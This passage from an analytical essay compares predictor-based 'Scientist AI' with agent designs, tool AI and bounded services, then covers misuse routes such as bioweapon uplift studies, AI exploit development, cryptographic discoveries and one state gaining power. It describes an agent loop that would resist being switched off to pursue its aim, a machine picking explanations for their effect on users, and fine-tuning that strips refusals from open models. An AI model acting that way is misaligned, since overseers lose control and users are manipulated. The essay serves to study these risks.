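The safer method might also need more computing power to reach the same ability. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested that the extra computing power could make an agent more likely to emerge, which would cancel some of the benefit. He did not know which effect would be larger and thought it might take experiments to find out.

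Bengio thinks the leading companies have ignored the idea because fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin was sceptical and argued that they would invest more if the design promised greater capability. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, but a proof about safety doesn't show that the system would be competitive.

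### What experiments could show

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Bengio told Wiblin in April that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering. LawZero said in July that it was proposing tests of the assumptions, and in November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) said researchers were still building the system.

Researchers could first test whether a small Predictor distinguishes claims from facts. They could ask it whether a gate works and, separately, whether the company would say that it works, then check that the answers differ when they should. The factual answer should stay the same when they rephrase or translate the question. If the Predictor gave the popular answer to both questions, the rewriting would have failed to separate claims from facts.

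Testing the safety bound is harder. The paper proposes training many networks, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none would only weakly support it, because no feasible search could distinguish a share of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Researchers could also check whether the features that training responds to predict which networks are dangerous.

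## Turning a predictor into an agent

The only action the flood program described earlier could take was to open a gate when the forecast passed a threshold. A slightly longer program can use the same kind of predictor to pursue almost any aim.

### A loop around a predictor

Suppose a river authority wants the water in a town to stay below the flood mark until Friday. It writes that aim into a program, which repeats four steps:

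1. List some possible actions, such as running the pumps or opening a gate upstream.
2. Ask the predictor how likely the aim is to come true after each action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the predictor's evidence and return to step 1.

In symbols, each round selects

chosen action = the a that maximizes P(aim | someone does a)

The probability has to describe what the action would cause. Relief gates tend to be open on nights when rivers flood, so a predictor that captured only this correlation would lead the program to keep them shut.

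As with the flood program, the whole system behaves like an agent even though the predictor has no goal. When a pump fails, using another pump scores higher in the next round of forecasts. If the predictor predicts a flood when the operators turn the program off, an action on the list that keeps the program running will get a high score. The system would then protect itself as a means to its aim, although no part of it wants to survive.

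*ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for describing what AI agents can do, notes that judging whether an action is likely to achieve a user's goal is equivalent to approximating an action-value function. In reinforcement learning, this function gives the total reward a system can expect after taking a given action. If achieving the goal earns 1 and missing it earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of success. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which presents the AIXI model, makes the general point that the problem of maximizing utility is "formally solved" once the true probabilities are known.

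Turning a predictor into an agent is harder in practice, because ten possible actions at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ plans, far too many to ask about one at a time. A useful agent needs a way to find promising plans as well as rate them. Language models help with this too, because they have learned from many plans that people wrote down.

Most agents in use in 2026 run a simpler loop, in which the model names the next action itself. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a version for robots. Ordinary software gathers the relevant information, the model reads it and picks an action, and the software carries out the action and records the result. The task ends when the model replies without naming an action. The control flow takes only a few lines of code, and coding agents use the same loop. In the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user supplies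 the goal as text. The loop runs for at most 50 steps by default, stops early if a separate check confirms success, and hands the task to a person if it detects no progress over three steps.

### Three plans and two rules

Step 3, the rule for choosing, strongly affects what the river authority's program does. Suppose the program is choosing among three plans, and "serious harm" means that someone drowns.

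| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear debris from the relief channel | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Open the upstream gates in stages | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Blow up an old levee | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Two decision rules can use the same six numbers from the predictor and select different plans. The first rule selects the plan with the highest chance of success, which is to blow up the levee. The second discards every plan with a chance of serious harm above 0.05, then selects the plan most likely to succeed among the rest, which is to open the gates.

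The program could also subtract a penalty for harm:

score = P(success) − w × P(serious harm)

Blowing up the levee scores best if the weight *w* is below about 0.39, the gates score best if it is between 0.39 and 20, and clearing debris scores best if it is above 20. A programmer who sets *w* to 0.3 has therefore chosen to blow up the levee, perhaps without realising it.

The safer rules account only for harms that somebody thought to ask about. Suppose that opening the gates also has a 0.30 chance of flooding a sewage works and contaminating the town's drinking water. The predictor would give this figure if queried, but the program queries it only about drowning and so opens the gates. Scientist AI's guardrail has the same limitation.

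Small risks can also add up across actions, as they can across the guardrail's answers. If the loop takes 50 actions and each has an independent 0.02 chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64.

Searching through many plans makes the predictor's mistakes more dangerous. If the program considers 1,000 reckless plans like the one for the levee, and the predictor wrongly puts the risk below 0.05 for 1% of them, about ten will pass the filter. Each has a 0.95 chance of success, so the program ranks them above opening the gates. It will almost certainly act on one of these errors, whereas someone who asked about a single reckless plan would have a 99% chance of getting a proper warning.

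The argument that a disaster would take many coordinated errors therefore doesn't apply to the loop. When a loop picks the best-looking plan out of thousands, one accidental error may be enough to cause a disaster.

### Tools that recommend and agents that act

The simplest way to make the loop safer is to remove step 3 and let people decide. Holden Karnofsky proposed this as "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it did not recommend donating to the institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. One of his complaints was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

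Karnofsky compared an agent with a tool. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can pick another. He argued that such a program has no reason to trick the driver, because neither calculating the routes nor displaying them is an instruction to make anything happen in the world. He thought this also distinguished tools from the oracles in earlier writing on AI safety, which he took to be agents trapped in a box.

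He favored tools partly because he thought agents were dangerous. Even if the world's best experts had checked a superintelligent agent's goal, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. With a tool, people could examine each recommendation before acting on it.

Some of Karnofsky's critics thought that a very capable AI would have to improve itself or gather its own data, and that either would make it an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. He said it could also treat its data as fixed and explain what further data would help, leaving people to collect it.

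Yudkowsky answered him later in 2012 that showing the user a plan is harder than it sounds. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence to produce a cancer cure, nobody may be able to check that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. People would then have to take the advice on faith, and their approval would add little protection.

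The machine also has to choose how to explain its plan. If it chooses the explanation with the best effect on the user, the explanation becomes an action. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die soon, and he takes his own life in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

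This example applies to machines that choose answers for their effects, and much less to a predictor that was never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. Plans from either are hard to check, and checking them has become harder. Levine notes that even the engineers who build current models often can't understand how they reach their conclusions, except by reading the reasoning the models write out. Newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything. A tool built from such a model can still recommend a plan, but it can't show the transparent calculation that Karnofsky had in mind.

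Karnofsky was right that recommending an action can be separated from taking it. A programmer can have the same model suggest a code change or make it. But he expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because nearly all the software he knew worked that way. Yudkowsky disagreed even about existing software, since cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone. The first chatbots matched Karnofsky's description, since they answered a prompt and stopped. As of late 2026, companies sell the leading models as agents that browse the web, run code and carry out long projects.

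### General ability from bounded services

A collection of limited systems might offer everything people want from a general agent. Drexler developed this idea, which he called "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can expand to cover any task without containing a single all-purpose system. The services can also speed up AI research by automating more of its steps and producing better systems, and none of them has to rewrite itself.

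A translation system can know a great deal and still do only one thing. Knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry would improve its translations, but each job would still consist of turning one text into another. Drexler argued that optimizing a system for speed and quality would focus its computation on the task, leaving none for unrelated plans such as world domination.

He also discussed a warning that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap people to experiment on. In his alternative, separate services would model cells, plan experiments, review proposals and manage budgets, and no system would receive the whole task. Doctors, patients and regulators would oversee the parts that affect people, as law and ethics already require. Developers could test each service separately, limit the information it receives, and have rival services look for faults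 in its proposals.

Drexler acknowledged there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, and he thought people probably would build general agents unless someone actively prevented it. He also warned that linked services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. This can happen easily, as in the river authority's loop, where a few lines of code turn three bounded services (listing actions, forecasting their results and operating a gate) into a system that pursues a goal.

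AI development since then supports part of his model. Developers still train a model first and then deploy a stable version. Some systems also divide up work much as he described. In one that Genewein and colleagues mention, several AIs hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. But he had expected many specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he accepted that such models suggested general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

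This undermines his claim that general agents would be harder to build than services. His point that useful work rarely needs an open-ended goal has held up better, since most commercial agents receive a task and stop when they finish it. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents got their goal from another AI, which is closer to what he feared from linked systems.

### Whether acting makes a system more capable

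The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools for economic and technical reasons. The economic reason is that customers want things done, and an agent can do them without waiting for a person. On the technical side, Branwen thought agents would also be better at knowing things, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, which software to consult and which experiment to run.

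Letting a model test its work and retry can make it much more reliable without making it more skilled. Suppose a model writes a program in 20 parts, each with a 95% chance of working. If it writes them all at once, the whole program works about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Now suppose it can test each part and retry once if the part fails. If the tests catch every fault and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, each part works with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the whole program works about 95% of the time.

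Much of the most impressive recent work is of this kind. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also cite an AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted fixes for them. It is hard to imagine a model doing either without running code and reading the results.

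However, a person could run the 20 tests and paste the results into a chat window, and the model would learn just as much. The advantage therefore comes from feedback, which a tool can also get from a patient user. But running thousands of tests this way would be too expensive. The actions that help most are also often quite limited. For example, testing code on an isolated computer gives a system far less power than controlling a bank account does.

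A moderate form of Branwen's technical claim is therefore right. Systems that can try things will usually outperform systems that can't, especially when nobody has recorded the answer yet. That doesn't mean a highly accurate predictor must be an agent, or that a capable agent needs a goal that extends beyond its task.

### Why buyers prefer agents

The economic claim doesn't depend on the technical one. Even if a tool's answers were as good as an agent's, many buyers would pay for the agent so they didn't have to read the answers themselves.

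Suppose a model can complete a step of a task for $1, and a person's time to check that step costs $10. Checking makes up 91% of the total cost. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year, and another of thirteenfold. After one thirteenfold fall in the model's price, checking would make up 99% of the cost, so human review would be almost the only expense left to cut. A company could check fewer steps or use another AI to check them, but either way people would see less of what the system does.

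Competition strengthens this pressure. Levine gives the example of a trading bot that earns more than human traders, although its creators can't explain why. Firms that refuse to use such systems may lose to firms that use them.

Karnofsky recognized that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that they would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act before one is very sure of it, and that the remedy was security against such people. He assumed reckless builders would be exceptions, so his reply is less convincing now that the largest AI companies routinely build agents.

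Drexler accepted that competition would lead people to give machines some decisions, but he thought people would keep the most important ones. Guiding a missile or trading shares requires speed, so waiting for a human to decide is a serious handicap. Strategy is made more slowly, and the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for very rapid strikes. An AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could pick one from a short list. Leaders also have an interest in keeping their authority.

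This is convincing for a decision such as whether to go to war, but less so where strategy grows out of many small choices. If a company's AI systems set its prices, screen its job applicants and choose its suppliers, the directors may still vote on a strategy each year, but they will have little independent knowledge of the business. Levine suggests that large institutions stay roughly in line with human interests partly because they are made up of humans, and that their aims could drift as AI agents replace the staff. Drexler himself noted that competition might favour advisers whose messages are appealing rather than accurate, which would weaken leaders' control even if they kept the formal power to decide.

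### Goals in code and goals in networks

People who build agents still have some choice about where to put the goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes putting any agency a system needs into explicit code that people can audit, with an honest predictor checking the system's actions. Anyone who reads the river authority's program can see the limit of 0.05, ask why it isn't 0.01, and change it. When training instead produces a goal inside a network, nobody can point to where it is stored, and it may differ from the goal the developers intended.

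A readable goal can still be the wrong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines goals that depend only on outcomes, not on how a system reaches them. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal of this kind will tend to cause a catastrophe. The result applies whether people write the goal in code or the system learns it from data.

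A humanoid robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe, but a superintelligent robot that expertly pursues a random goal may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The danger comes from combining competence with a goal that leaves out most of what people care about. To make such a goal safe, its designers would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about their preferences.

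This is a problem for readable goals, because a goal must be short to be easy to read. A line of 80 characters, stored at 8 bits each, holds at most 640 bits. The goal "Keep the river below the flood mark, with a drowning risk under 0.05" leaves out the drinking water, the farms, the fish and nearly everything else the town values.

The proof assumes that most of the outcomes a very capable system could bring about would be nearly worthless to people. That is plausible for a machine that can remake the world, but much less plausible for one that can only operate a few gates. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

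Explicit code makes such limits easier to impose. The river authority can leave explosives off the list of possible actions, which rules out the levee plan no matter how well it scores. It can require a person's approval for anything irreversible. It can also revise the goal every week, whereas the proof concerns a fixed goal.

The code could also use what the predictor knows about people. For example, it might discard any plan that most residents would reject if they understood it. Drexler recommended using predictive models of human approval in roughly this way. The rule is still one line long, and it covers the drinking water without mentioning it. But which plans it discards now depends mostly on the network, so people can no longer check the goal just by reading the code. They also have to trust the predictor's account of what residents would reject.

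Most agents in 2026 fall between these designs. The user's goal is readable text, but the model chooses each action internally, and its training affects how it interprets the goal and what else it takes into account. In the river authority's program, people can also inspect the list of actions, the forecast for each one and the rule that selects between them. If the predictor is honest and the loop runs slowly enough for someone to intervene, inspecting these parts makes mistakes in the goal easier to find and correct. It does not protect against a person who writes a harmful goal on purpose.

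## Catastrophe through the people who use the answers

Even if a predictor has no goals, people could use its true answers to cause mass harm, for example by building a weapon. One group could keep the answers to itself and gain power over everyone else. People could also cause a catastrophe by acting on answers that were wrong or irrelevant.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse can begin with a system working as intended. They also insist that every step from an initial hazard to an existential outcome needs its own argument. Showing that a machine could help someone make a weapon doesn't show that the damage would spread worldwide, that nobody could stop it, or that the survivors could never recover.

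### Knowledge as the danger

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the main danger of superintelligent machines is the power they would give to whoever used them. He thinks this danger would remain even if people controlled the machines perfectly, and that debates about AI focus too much on whether machines will escape human control. People who find a rogue machine implausible may therefore dismiss the whole risk too quickly.

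Nielsen argues that helpful truths are closely related to dangerous ones. Quantum mechanics made much of modern medicine, materials science and electronics possible, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Similarly, a machine that understood biology well enough to cure most diseases would probably know a lot about how to cause them.

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for help with an extremely deadly virus. Some people do want to end the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse its leaders had predicted. Some of its members had scientific training. Police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian Nielsen cites, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Aum wanted to kill on a vast scale but lacked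 the competence, and Nielsen fears that AI will make such competence common.

How much damage one such group could do depends partly on what there is to discover. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not black, partly because they need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would have been destroyed, because some of the millions of people able to make one would have used it.

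He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide variety of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

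Suppose that one person in a million would use a doomsday technology if they could, and that *n* people can. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them uses it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

With 1,000 capable experts, this is about 0.1%. With a million it is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. A machine that gave everyone an expert's knowledge could raise *n* enormously without making anyone more malicious.

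Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His definition of "devastation" includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Humanity might recover from such an event, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

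Nielsen accepts that nobody yet knows a "recipe for ruin", his name for a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Understanding this danger helped lead many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life to publicly abandon it and explain the risk.

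### The steps from an answer to an attack

A person who wants to kill on a large scale needs more than a correct answer. He also needs materials, practical skill and enough time to finish before anyone notices. Roughly,

P(attack) = P(knowledge) × P(materials) × P(skill) × P(not caught)

where each probability assumes that he has cleared the earlier hurdles. Suppose the four figures are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, so that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A machine that supplied all the knowledge would raise the first figure to 1 and the total to one in a hundred. The increase cannot exceed tenfold unless the machine also helps with the other hurdles or encourages more people to try.

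The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of forecasters. They thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

### Evidence from the laboratory

On written tests, AI has removed much of the knowledge hurdle. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, the AI users were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models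 often scored even higher alone, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

Laboratory work is harder to learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest controlled trial of whether AI helps with it. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless substitute.

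In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

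These results are evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so some of its members might have finished if they had had more time.

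Later work has weakened the most reassuring interpretation, that a lack of hands-on skill stopped the novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. In the original analysis, 56 people appeared to have chosen suitable materials and only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, a success rate of 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models explained part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

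In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) divide practical skill into basic techniques, which people can learn in weeks, and the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to harm need only the basic techniques. That claim is hard to test safely, and the trial's low completion rates suggest that most beginners can fail even a simplified series of tasks.

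Automation could lower this hurdle further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into molecular biology experiments. Humans built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations didn't involve living cells, and Turner notes that they don't show that novices could do dangerous work.

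Trials with novices may also miss the people who pose the greatest risk. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI can "raise the ceiling" for experts, who can use it to test far more designs than before. Experts already have the skill and perhaps the laboratory, so better knowledge may help them more than it helps novices.

The best evidence, from the 2025 trial, is already dated because the models tested are far behind those of late 2026. Newer tests rarely include laboratory work. For example, the AI developer Reflection compared its model Beam with an existing one by giving novices five hours to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that this test did not measure laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work. The company's own laboratory trials are at an early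 stage. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds the evidence mixed and reports that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Getting the materials is probably now the step where an attack is easiest to stop. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, so their trial did not measure how hard these are to get. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and police can watch for suspicious purchases. A predictor's answers cannot replace a physical ingredient, though they might help someone find a way around these controls.

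Even a successful attack would usually fall short of an existential catastrophe. People live in many places and circumstances, and some would probably survive a pandemic far worse than any in history. Nielsen's best response is that a disease that killed most people might also cause wars and collapse food and power supplies. That could make recovery much harder, but neither the laboratory trials nor the forecasts address whether it would make recovery impossible.

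### Hacking

Computer attacks need few materials, and an attacker can easily copy a working method. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It distinguishes finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw to make the software do something unauthorised.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's exploit-development ability a "step-change" and say it was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model's release.

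The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws reported for 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so much of the increase may have come from extra searching. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

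Mythos Preview is not a pure predictor. Epoch AI attributes the model's generally low rate of false alarms partly to its skill with exploits, which helps it confirm that a suspected flaw is real. A system that only answered questions could still point out the flaw, but the user would have to confirm it. A skilled attacker might need little more help than that.

The least likely step between a software flaw and an existential catastrophe is that defenders fail to contain the damage. Once they know about the flaw, they can write a patch and send it to every affected computer. Patching is often slow, and Epoch AI thinks that if such models were widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A long failure of electricity, hospitals and food deliveries could kill a great many people. But computers can be repaired, and the failure would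 end humanity's prospects only if it outlasted every attempt to restore those services.

### A theorem with security consequences

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of mathematical results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography protects information with hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers designed it to resist quantum computers, which could break some older codes. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

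The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, an exponential method might take 2ⁿ steps and a quasi-polynomial one n^(log₂ n). If *n* is 1,024, the exponential method takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the quasi-polynomial one takes 2¹⁰⁰, which is still about a million trillion trillion. The formulas for a real attack are more complicated, and the size at which the attack becomes practical depends on their details.

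In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the current US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to codes designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

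A theorem is nearly pure knowledge. It does nothing by itself, and it would be just as true if a machine without goals had found it. Attackers could improve on the idea in this particular theorem, but they would also need a suitable quantum computer. Defenders get an early warning and better reasons to trust some designs over others.

A practical attack on a widely used encryption method would be more serious. Anyone who had stored encrypted messages could then read them, and no later update would protect those messages. This would expose many secrets without destroying civilisation, but a government that could do it first would gain considerable power over its rivals.

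### One group with a much better predictor

Suppose only one government had a predictor that could forecast rivals' decisions, find weaknesses in their defences and identify domestic opponents before they organised. The government might use the predictor to disarm every rival and then stay in power permanently. This would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended to kill anyone.

Bostrom describes how a technology can make destruction attractive to ordinary leaders. During the Cold War, each superpower hid nuclear missiles on submarines so an enemy who struck first would still face retaliation. He imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. A first strike would then look much safer, and each side would have reason to attack first.

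Suppose a country has ten nuclear-armed submarines, and a rival's predictor has an independent 90% chance of locating each one. The chance of finding all ten is only 35%. If the chance of locating each one rises to 99%, the chance of finding all ten is 90%, and at 99.9% it is 99%. A small gain in accuracy could therefore turn a suicidal attack into one that a frightened leader might consider, even though the predictor only reports where the submarines are.

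The weakest assumption in this scenario is that the lead would be large and last long enough to use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which shows that one company can control access to an unusually capable model. But rivals were not far behind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was itself about three months ahead of the trend. A few months might be enough to steal secrets, but probably not to build weapons and conquer the world. An aspiring dictator would also need soldiers and officials to obey him, although software that acts on a predictor's answers could reduce the number he needs.

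Measures against misuse can make this danger worse. Bostrom argues that if individuals could easily cause mass destruction, preventing it might require surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government, though he doesn't claim this settles whether such powers are desirable. A predictor that helped the police find future terrorists could also help a regime find future dissidents.

In a postscript from June 2025, Nielsen says that strengthening institutions and defences across society is nearly always a better choice than work that makes AI companies more powerful. Spreading defensive knowledge is difficult, however, because the same facts may also help attackers. Restricting access to the predictor would reduce the number of people who could misuse it, but would increase the power of those who keep it.

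### When people act on bad answers

A predictor can also contribute to disaster when nobody means any harm. People might act on a wrong or incomplete answer, repeat the mistake around the world, and notice it only when they can no longer reverse the damage.

Bostrom's example is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists had also calculated that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

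A machine could make a similar mistake with no intent to deceive if its data left out the crucial fact. It could also answer the wrong question correctly. Suppose a town asks how likely a flood is this year, the machine correctly answers 1%, and the town builds houses in the valley. The town needed to know the risk over the life of the houses. The chance of at least one flood in fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, if the annual risk stays the same and each year is independent.

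Errors spread further when everyone relies on the same system. If 100 governments make independent forecasts, each with a 1% chance of missing a certain danger, the chance that all of them miss it is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If they all use one predictor with the same 1% chance of missing it, the chance that they all miss it is 1%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that shared models could cause failures in many institutions at once. Governments that kept some separate sources of advice would be better protected, even if each source was slightly less accurate.

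In the 2025 laboratory trial, models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. AI users requested materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often as the internet group's. People who used AI more heavily were no better at growing cells. Such mistakes could hinder someone trying to make a weapon, but they could also mislead someone running a hospital. A more accurate model would reduce the danger from error but increase the danger from misuse.

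The participants did learn from disappointment. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A failed experiment can give feedback within days, but people may not find out for decades that advice about the climate, a new technology or the structure of a government was wrong.

In most scenarios that begin with an error, the main obstacle to catastrophe is therefore the time people have to correct it. People usually notice when something is going wrong, and Nielsen accepts that correcting problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, with serious exceptions such as asbestos and leaded petrol. To cause an existential catastrophe, a mistake would have to do irreversible harm at once or stay hidden until the harm was irreversible.

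Dependence on a predictor could remove people's ability to correct mistakes. If officials let it guide every decision for a generation, they might lose the knowledge to question it, and voters might lose any practical way to overrule it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this loss of control becomes existential only when people also lose every realistic means of regaining it. Keeping trained staff who can work without the predictor is a fairly cheap safeguard.

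### Refusing to answer

The obvious protection is to withhold dangerous answers, as Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to do and as many chatbots already do for some requests. Nielsen doubts that refusals will hold for long. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple aim with a clear standard of success, while deciding which truths are too dangerous involves values that people dispute. Armed forces, companies and open-source developers will set different limits.

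People can also remove refusals from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made such a model far more helpful with pandemic agents. A company that keeps its model on its own computers has more control, because it can monitor questions and block users.

A refusal can reveal information. In Bostrom's story of a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to make them and wants his colleagues to stop publishing related work. They have little reason to listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. Similarly, a predictor that answers a thousand questions about chemistry and refuses the next one suggests that the answer is dangerous. Designers can reduce this problem by making refusals broad, but the predictor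 would then refuse many harmless questions.

Withholding a discovery still gives defenders time, and some defences need only that. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) describes discoveries about cryptography now in use, separate from Anthropic's results. These discoveries remained unpublished while US officials, who saw no "immediate and widespread threat", urged a faster switch to newer codes. If someone else would eventually make the same discoveries, the value of secrecy depends on how quickly people replace the old systems.

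### Removing dangerous material from training

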